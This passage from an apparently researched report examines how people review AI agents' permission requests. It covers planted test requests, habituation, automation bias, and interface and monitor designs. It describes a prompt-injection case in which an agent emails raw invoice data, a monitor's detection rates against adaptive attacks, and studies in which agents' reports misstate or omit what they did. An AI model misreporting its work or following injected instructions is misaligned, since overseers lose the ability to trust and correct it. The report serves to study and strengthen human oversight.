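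### Measuring catch rates with planted requests

Real dangerous requests are too rare for an organisation to measure how often reviewers catch them, and the ones that reviewers approve may never be discovered. The organisation can instead plant fake dangerous requests among the real ones. The software records the reviewer's answer and discards the fake request, so nothing runs even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person in an artificial setting, but an organisation could do this continuously in ordinary work.

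Airports have used the method for years. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of real passengers' bags and record how many the security officers find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a catch rate of 88% at one European airport, and earlier studies found between 80% and 90%. Under European rules, officers at many airports whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they screen bags again. The planted images are also meant to keep officers alert, because people find fewer threats when threats are rare, and to give them feedback that they almost never get from real work. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day usually gets no such feedback and no such help staying alert.

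The 88% figure doesn't predict how often people will catch dangerous requests in software. Baggage officers are trained and certified, searching is their whole job, and they know that the system is testing them, whereas a developer sees a permission prompt as an interruption to other work.

A planted threat must also look real, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes and the measured detection rate will be too high. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the projected images. The officers judged that 34% had a visual flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or were implausible, such as a weapon lying where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be planting a request to wipe the disk in the middle of a spreadsheet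 task. A more realistic plant would fit the task except for one dangerous detail, such as a request to email the correct invoice totals to an address one letter different from the auditor's.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend such tests in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An organisation can invent requests, so that it already knows the right answers, or replay requests from its own records. For replayed requests, reviewers with enough time first decide the right answers, and the organisation then compares their verdicts with those of reviewers under a normal workload. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each. When the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or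 bring in more people.

Measuring a catch rate takes a lot of prompts. If the true rate is about 50%, an organisation needs roughly 100 planted requests to estimate it to within ten percentage points. With one planted request in every 200 prompts, that means 20,000 prompts. A developer who answers 100 a day would need 200 working days, but a team of twenty would need ten. Planted requests are therefore more practical for measuring a team or comparing two prompt designs than for scoring one person.

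The false refusal rate is easier to get. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so the share of real requests that people refuse is almost the same as the false refusal rate (3.01% and 3.00% for the second reviewer in the table). Planted requests and ordinary logs would therefore be enough to calculate d′. Refusing a harmless command because it was clumsy would still count as a false refusal, so it would help to ask people for their reasons now and then.

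AI companies do not appear to have published such tests of their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a different task from runtime approval, in which employees read records of agents' work that automated monitors have flagged. Outside testers have planted failures in agents' records to see what the monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers. They propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that get past both the monitors and the people, which would include flaws no person ever saw. They warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

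The same method could work for approving a whole tool configuration, for which catch rates are missing. A firm could add the home directory search to the auditor assistant's configuration before the administrator reviews it, then remove it afterwards whether or not the administrator approved it. The planted capability would have to be one that the task clearly does not need, which rules out the calendar. Administrators approve far fewer configurations than developers approve commands, so one firm might wait years for 100 results. Researchers would probably have to recruit people and give them many configurations to review.

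## Why do reviewers approve without examining?

Suppose the auditor's assistant asks to run a script that uploads the user's home directory, and the user clicks "allow" within a second. The user may have stopped reading the prompts after fifty similar ones. Or perhaps no earlier prompt was dangerous, the user trusts the agent, or the totals are due in ten minutes. The prompt may also show only a file name, so reading it for longer would not help. All five explanations account for the same click, but they predict different patterns of mistakes.

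| Explanation | When reviewers should miss more | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation to repeated prompts | After many similar prompts | Fewer or more varied prompts, and breaks |
| Rarity of dangerous requests | When few requests are dangerous, even at the first prompt of the day | A higher share of dangerous requests among the prompts |
| Automation bias, or deferring to a machine | When an agent proposes the action, especially one with a good record | Making up one's mind before seeing the proposal |
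| Pressure to finish | Near a deadline, or when a refusal stops the work | More time, or a reward for careful review |
| Lack of information or expertise | When the prompt hides the danger or the reviewer can't interpret it | Clearer information, or a more expert reviewer |

### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by scanning people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that.

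*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) compared how the brain responds to repeated security warnings and ordinary software screens. Twenty-two people aged 20 to 27 viewed 20 warnings and 20 ordinary screens in a brain scanner, six times each in random order. Another 20 screens appeared only once, to check that people were not simply getting tired. Participants saw each image for three seconds and pressed a key to indicate whether it was common or uncommon in their experience. Over the six showings, activity declined steadily in most of the brain areas that responded to repetition, but rose in two areas that belong to a network associated with mind wandering. Some areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but in those areas the responses to both faded at about the same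 rate.

Nobody in the scanner had to approve or refuse anything. Spending less effort on a warning one has already read is also reasonable, and does harm only when the wording changes and the reader doesn't notice. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, cites a 2013 experiment in which people saw a rapid series of identical dialogs, and only 14% immediately noticed when the text changed. Anthropic put 1,053 people in much the same position in a test that replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command.

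Vance and colleagues also ran a longer, five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking. Attention to warnings recovered at least partly overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. In their three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less. The decline was slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example by turning red or growing. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's summary, puts the benefit of such changes at 20%.

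An agent's prompts usually share one design, while the command inside differs each time. People may therefore get used to the design and stop reading the command. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings* that people who dismiss ordinary notifications all day may already be habituated to a security warning they have never seen, because the two look alike. They proposed an experiment to test this. If they are right, a new user could click through an agent's first prompt out of habit.

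### Rare dangers

Rarity depends on the proportion of prompts that are dangerous, regardless of how many prompts the person has seen. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the proportion of trials containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which cites this result, adds that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

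When targets are rare, people answer "absent" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to the experiments reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need a stronger impression of danger before they report a target. A reviewer of agent requests might similarly go from catching 80% of dangerous requests and refusing 20% of harmless ones to catching 50% and refusing 5%, with almost no change in the ability to tell the two apart (d′). If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, the higher threshold wrongly refuses about 1,500 fewer harmless requests but lets through three more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile unless those three do serious damage.

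*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a baggage image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. A permission prompt likewise waits for an answer. But a screener looks for known kinds of object, whereas the reviewer of a command has to understand a line of text and decide what counts as dangerous. Even so, the rarity of threats may partly explain why Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of them than the players of scalex.dev's game, who met far more threats.

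The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. Making reviewers wait before they can click "allow" might therefore do little to help them notice rare risks. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

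### Trust in the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses it together with anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before reaching their own. Users are prone to both when they answer a permission prompt, because they first learn of an action when the agent proposes it. The paper cites research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct once it passed its tests.

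Practitioners report both trust and doubt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Yet 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool without assuming that it did what it claimed. Claude Code users also reject many of the plans they see, so they are willing to overrule the agent on some things.

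Checking a reliable agent less often is sensible up to a point, but a high approval rate doesn't show where that point is. Researchers could isolate automation bias by showing two groups the same dangerous command and telling one that an agent wrote it and the other that a colleague did. If the first group approved it more often, they would be deferring to the machine. Without such a comparison, the evidence that automation bias affects tool approvals is indirect.

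### Haste, and what practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed their 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and based the survey questions on the answers. Of the 115 people surveyed, 107 answered the questions on permissions. When asked how they handle requests, with more than one answer allowed, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. About a third (34%) said they had become less careful over time. On another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers from professional networks and online communities, and nobody observed how they handled requests.

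In the interviews, one developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work would let the agent generate everything, read nothing and test the result afterwards. Another complained that an agent which needs a click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Their impatience is understandable, because examining requests always causes delay, while the harm it might prevent is unlikely and may fall on someone else. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 30 seconds to examine, a developer has to spend more than eight hours examining requests for every dangerous one.

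Fatigue and haste are hard to separate in such accounts. Salerno and colleagues found that 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning "because of time, fatigue, or information overload", an answer that combines three causes. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A person who has allowed the same command twenty times may have wanted it to run or just to dismiss the prompt.

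Most people pay more attention to requests that look risky. In the survey, 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access. These rules are sensible, but searching the whole home directory is read-only, so it would get less scrutiny than creating a spreadsheet in the finance folder. Many of these people would object if they knew what the search could find, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

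### Prompts that reveal too little

Some reviewers look closely and still cannot judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex in which the user asks to replace one word in a file. To confirm the change, the user has to read a line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The prompt also includes an option to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, so the user may end up allowing later edits without a prompt. A short command that runs a script, such as `python3 setup.py`, can be just as hard to judge.

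Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers read 100 reports to define categories of cause, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels by hand.

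They found that the model contributed to 168 reports, the software around it to 218, and user review to 105. Many reports had more than one cause. Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 involved automatic approval, often because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking. The prompt was uninformative in 31 of the 105, and some reports involved both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt.

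In the 80 cases of automatic approval, a clearer prompt would probably not have prevented the harm, because no one was being asked. Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to fatigue, since a session can otherwise produce hundreds of prompts. That is plausible, but a user might also turn prompts off on the first day because of a deadline or because the prompts are unreadable. Neither category covers people who see a clear prompt and approve it carelessly. They may seldom post about it, and a user who has lost files is more likely to blame the agent in public. The counts therefore show that both problems occur, but not how often inattention leads to harm.

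Lack of expertise is harder to measure because people may not recognise it in themselves. Almost half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they understood the agent's behaviour only partly or not at all, but 73% of survey respondents claimed to understand it fully. Interviewees had time to explain what they did not know, while survey respondents were asked to choose an answer. Several interviewees could follow an agent's output but not how it decided what to do or when to ask permission.

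### Does approving make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. A good reviewer needs sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Someone who mostly approves an agent's steps gets little practice in doing the work, and so is poorly prepared for the rare moment when the agent goes wrong. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on users' approvals could make the problem worse, because tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Agents would then produce more of them, which would weaken review further.

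The drop in Anthropic's catch rate during long sessions is consistent with this argument's claim that attention declines over hours. Its claim that skills decline over months has less support. Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, where one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. A developer who has approved commands for a year may have lost some skill, but may also have learned what dangerous commands look like. To find out, researchers would have to compare such developers with similar people who had spent the year typing the commands themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

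One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. This difference makes the user's task harder, but practice may still help, especially with training and feedback like those airport officers get.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, ways to get people to think before they approve. In pre-commitment, users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. With a reasoning probe, users at a high-stakes moment answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Mitchell and colleagues drew many of these ideas from earlier research on other systems, and the paper includes no tests of them on agents' permission prompts.

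A reasoning probe could plausibly counter habit and deference. A user who had to explain why the auditor's assistant needs the whole home directory would struggle to find a reason. But the question would not reveal what `monthly_totals.py` contains, and a user in a hurry could type "needed for the task" every time. People would probably also get used to probes that appeared at every prompt, and limiting them to high-stakes moments would require the software to detect those moments.

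Pre-commitment is awkward for single commands, because users can't decide about a command they haven't seen. But before the work starts, they could list the folders and recipients the task needs, then compare each request with that list. In the auditor example, the user would list the finance folder and the auditor's address, so a search of the home directory would stand out.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining such measures with breaks, task rotation and planted errors, none of which depends on the reviewer's judgement in the moment. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

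### How much does fatigue explain?

Fatigue that builds up over a session cannot be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. They missed 910 of the 1,053 commands overall, but they missed about 83% even early in a session. At that rate throughout, they would have missed about 874, so the decline during sessions accounts for about 36 misses, or 4% of all misses. Even after 50 or more prompts, when testers missed about 95%, most of the misses would have occurred at the early rate too.

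Repetition may still have contributed to the early misses. In laboratory studies, attention to a warning falls after two or three exposures, so testers may have stopped reading early in the session. Those who had used agents before may also have already been in the habit of not reading. But the other explanations fit the early misses just as well. The testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command, they were trying to complete a coding task, and some may not have understood what the command would do.

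An experiment could separate several of these causes by making the first prompt the dangerous one. Half the participants would use agents daily, and half would never have used one. If only the daily users missed the danger, earlier habits would be the likely cause. If both groups missed it and a plain explanation of the command helped them notice it, they had lacked information. The experimenters could tell another group in advance that a third of the prompts would be dangerous. If this group refused more commands of both kinds, harmless and dangerous, the warning would mainly have made them more suspicious.

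The best remedy depends on why reviewers approve without examining. In Anthropic's study, removing all the fatigue that built up during sessions would have raised the catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%. Showing reviewers fewer prompts may help more, because it also makes them less rushed and dangerous requests less rare. Suppose a sandbox removes 840 harmless prompts out of 1,000 and leaves the one dangerous request among the remaining 160. At 30 seconds each, examining them takes 80 minutes instead of more than eight hours. The dangerous share rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is still below the 1% at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed many targets.

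A reviewer who can't tell what `setup.py` does needs to know which files the script will open and where it will send data, or needs a colleague who can work it out. Better information doesn't help someone who approves without looking, and a longer prompt may make a hurried person skip more of it. An organisation that plants fake requests could time the answers to get a first idea of which problem it has. If most of the wrong approvals come within a second, it should start by cutting the number of prompts. If people study a request for a minute and still approve it, the prompt probably needs better information.

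## Does showing more information, or arranging it differently, help reviewers?

A reviewer may study a dangerous request and still approve it because a fact is missing, or because all the facts are on the screen but the reviewer doesn't connect them. Showing more information supplies the missing fact but gives the reviewer more to connect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) separately tested adding facts and arranging them better for runtime approval. Adding facts substantially reduced unsafe approvals. Better arrangement may have reduced them further, but the study was too small to be sure.

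### An allowed email with a forbidden attachment

The study's main example resembles the auditor's assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection, then copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to email it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the file contains the raw invoice rows, which the agent copied there several steps earlier.

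Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Limiting the assistant to the auditor's address would block prohibited recipients but still allow this email.

A full log of the agent's steps contains the evidence, but the reviewer has to find it. *HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool that picks out the evidence in web agents' logs. Across 96 runs in the paper, the agents took 12.3 steps on average, and only 3.1 of those were evidence for checking the answer, so about three-quarters of the steps in a full log were irrelevant to that check.

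Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to save the reviewer this search. It quotes the user's original instruction at the top of the screen, followed by the file's history and the exact pending action, with its tool, attachment and recipient. Directly above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the approved auditor. The interface highlights the two earlier steps behind this statement, and the reviewer can open them. It does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with "summary totals only".

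### Four versions of one prompt

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, reviewed an agent's requests. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface (the paper does not report whether assignment was random). After two practice trials, each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some were 12 steps long.

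The simplest interface showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file name and the recipient. The log interface also showed the user's instructions and a complete list of events in time order. The ledger differed from the log interface only in how it arranged the same facts. The discrimination measure d′ in the table is calculated from the published counts.

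| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and time-ordered log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

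People with the ledger approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the short description. They also refused more harmless ones, 14.2% instead of 8.3%, so some of the improvement could come from suspicion alone. The d′ column is a check on that. The ledger's catch rate of 75.8% and false refusal rate of 14.2% give a d′ of 0.70 − (−1.07), or 1.77. If people with the short description had simply become suspicious enough to refuse 14.2% of harmless requests, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones, up from 45%. People with the ledger caught 76%, so more than half of the gain looks like better judgement.

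That conclusion is tentative, because d′ is hard to estimate from 240 decisions per interface. A rough 95% interval for the whole gain of 0.5 runs from about zero to 1.1, and this is too narrow because it treats each person's 12 decisions as independent.

Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. At the rates in the table, reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more of them than reviewers using the short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and spend roughly 47 more hours reviewing. A company might well accept this for emails to outsiders but not for every command.

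Catch rates in real use would probably be lower with all four interfaces. Even with the short description, the volunteers had a catch rate of 45%, more than three times that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but they saw dangerous requests far more often and had no other task than reviewing. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

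### More facts, or the same facts arranged better

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers more information. The rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log interface than with the short description, with a rough interval of 10 to 35 points if all decisions are independent. The log interface added both the instructions and the history, so it's unclear which mattered more. The instructions may have mattered a great deal, because without them a reviewer had little reason to object to raw invoice rows. A real user who had recently written the instructions would need the reminder less than a volunteer judging somebody else's agent.

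Comparing the log interface with the ledger isolates the effect of arrangement. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues estimated a difference of −7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8) after adjusting for task type, task length, trial order, and differences between people and between scenarios. The ledger's arrangement may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals, or none. Researchers would need at least 75 people per interface to test a difference this size reliably. It would also help to register the analysis in advance, which Hossain and colleagues did not do.

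The other differences between these two interfaces are also small. After adjustment, approval of harmless requests was 1.7 points lower with the ledger (interval −10.9 to 7.5), and comprehension was 5.1 points higher (−4.1 to 14.8). The ledger's clearest benefit was speed, with decisions taking about 5.4 seconds less, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) only just excludes zero. The volunteers found the ledger about as demanding as the log, and both much more demanding than the short description.

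With the ledger, unsafe approvals of cumulative violations fell from 29 to 22 out of 80 (about 9 percentage points), and those of local violations fell from 10 to 7 out of 40 (7.5 points). If the ledger works by connecting earlier steps to the current request, it should help mainly with cumulative violations, because reviewers can spot local ones without that connection. Perhaps a plain statement just above the buttons makes people more careful whatever the violation, though the numbers are too small to tell.

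The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to describe a file that has passed through several others, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead. This gap is serious because reviewers most need help with long chains.

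In a smaller study that also held the facts roughly constant, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared a new display of an agent's work with an existing dashboard that had the same categories of information. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, such as how long the agent had spent on a step or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% against 80%. One person's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The participants were told where to look, and nobody had to decide whether an action was safe. Good arrangement evidently helps people find a fact they are looking for, but a reviewer often doesn't know which fact to look for. In scalex.dev's game, many players approved a dangerous script even though its text was on the screen.

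### The software behind the statement

Every statement in the volunteers' study was correct. In a real product, software would have to produce the statements. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor for doing this separately, without human reviewers. The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects and ignores the agent's own description of them. When the agent makes a file from other files, the monitor treats the new file as descended from all of them, so it can link report.csv to the raw invoice rows. A legitimate file of totals also descends from those rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent made a file as well as what it used.

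The monitor classifies each action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. On 120 scripted violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" for 2. It flagged 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Without its links between files, it flagged only 60% of the cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier steps, it flagged 20%. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, the rate was 64%, and against attacks adapted to the monitor it was 75%. Since many real tools don't report everything they do, the 64% may be closer to what an ordinary company would get.

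Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block both violations and unknowns by itself. They ran 120 attacks on each of two small open models acting as agents, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The number of runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 with Llama and from 58 to 7 with Qwen. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

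The monitor's d′ was about 3 on its scripted cases, compared with 1.77 for people using the ledger. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but it raises the question of why a person should decide when the monitor's result is clear. Hossain and colleagues propose that the software block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing. The volunteers never saw such notes, so nobody yet knows how well people would handle them.

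A wrong statement could be worse than none. If the monitor fails to connect report.csv with the invoice rows, the reviewer sees an orderly screen with no sign of trouble. Hossain and colleagues identify this risk and call for a study using deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

### Faster checking, more confidence and the same errors missed

Three earlier studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) give a reason to take that risk seriously. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps beside it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who mostly checked finished work. The results therefore don't measure approval of an action in advance, but the participants faced the same problem of finding one mistake in a long record.

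In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them arrived at the right total. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the basket, when it held two.

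The second study compared three summaries of completed tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification". The specification was a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the buyer of a museum membership would bring no guests. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each summary, which may explain some of the difference, and people took the longest with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that process easy to follow, but people can easily miss mistakes within a step.

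For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the original, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as meaningful.

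The published percentages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. Yet when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. That difference is large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but it is based on 11 wrong acceptances per interface, and its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved includes zero. The new interface may have made people faster and more confident, but there is no sign that it helped them catch more errors.

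### What would reconcile the two studies

The two studies found similar gains in accuracy, although they seem to disagree about whether better arrangement helps. The share of correct decisions was 3.3 percentage points higher with the ledger than with the time-ordered log, and the specification interface raised it by 4.2 points. Both interfaces saved time, but neither study was large enough to show that the gain in accuracy was real. The main difference is that the ledger's gain came from unsafe requests, where accuracy matters most.

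Hossain and colleagues report that people judged their own accuracy better with the ledger, with a Brier score of 0.143 instead of 0.164. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. But it also tends to fall when people get more answers right. Someone whose stated confidence always equaled their overall accuracy would score 0.174 when right 77.5% of the time and 0.155 when right 80.8% of the time, a drop nearly as large as the one observed. People using the ledger could still have been more confident in their mistakes, which Hossain and colleagues could check by reporting confidence for the unsafe approvals alone.

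Another likely reason for the difference is that the interfaces' claims came from different sources. The ledger's statements described recorded events, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made their checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. They suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence.

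An agent's own report also leaves out most of what it did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real programming sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of what the agent had done, and reports left out just as much in sessions that later needed correction. The more an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Any summary has to leave most things out, but here the agent chooses what to omit. For report.csv, a summary such as "prepared the report for the auditor" would be true but would hide the violation.

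The check marks also gave reviewers a verdict, whereas the ledger left them to reach their own. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) examined a similar contrast in fact-checking. Some participants saw only retrieved passages, while others saw a ChatGPT explanation that included its judgement of whether the claim was true. The explanations helped except when the model was convincingly wrong. A verdict makes any decision easier, including a wrong one. Without a verdict, reviewers have to at least consider whether "raw rows" and "totals only" are compatible.

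The two kinds of task also call for different checks. Everything a reviewer needed to judge report.csv was on the screen, but to judge the aquarium prices, they had to realise that the agent had never found one of them or had not looked at the right page. Arranging a record better can't reveal a source the agent never opened. Several participants in the third study said they would still want a search engine to check whether something was missing.

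*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a more general account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the ease of accepting it. In three experiments with 340, 340 and 286 participants, explanations made no difference to overreliance on an easy task, but reduced it when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easier. Higher pay for accuracy also reduced overreliance. The ledger fits this account because reviewers look at two steps instead of searching through 12. The specification interface made checking easier too, but it also made accepting easier, since a person could count the green marks and stop. Salerno and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews that the reasoning an agent displays helps with oversight only if users can keep up with it and understand it.

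### Confidence is a poor sign that a reviewer has checked

If better displays can raise people's confidence without helping them detect more problems, designers shouldn't judge displays by that confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. People fixed 28 of 71 these defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the tasks where they didn't, although they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

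The participants could read all of the code and run any test they liked, so they did not lack access to the evidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after one in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found this difference in a small part of their data, but it suggests that a warning may not keep people alert for long.

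People can also become less confident in what they see without checking it better. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI system's answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated screen kept them from using the evidence. An approval prompt could fail in the same way if people felt uneasy about report.csv but clicked "allow" because the auditor was waiting.

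To reconcile these findings, a study would have to vary the source of the statement and the presence of a verdict separately. Some reviewers would see statements drawn from recorded events and others would see the agent's own account, each with or without a check mark. A few statements in every group would be wrong, and the researchers would record how often reviewers caught the errors and how confident they were in each unsafe approval. The same design could test a whole tool configuration, but there is no history before the agent starts, so the statement would have to describe what could happen, for example that the assistant could find any file in the home directory and email it to anyone.

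## Does splitting a bundle into separate items improve scrutiny?

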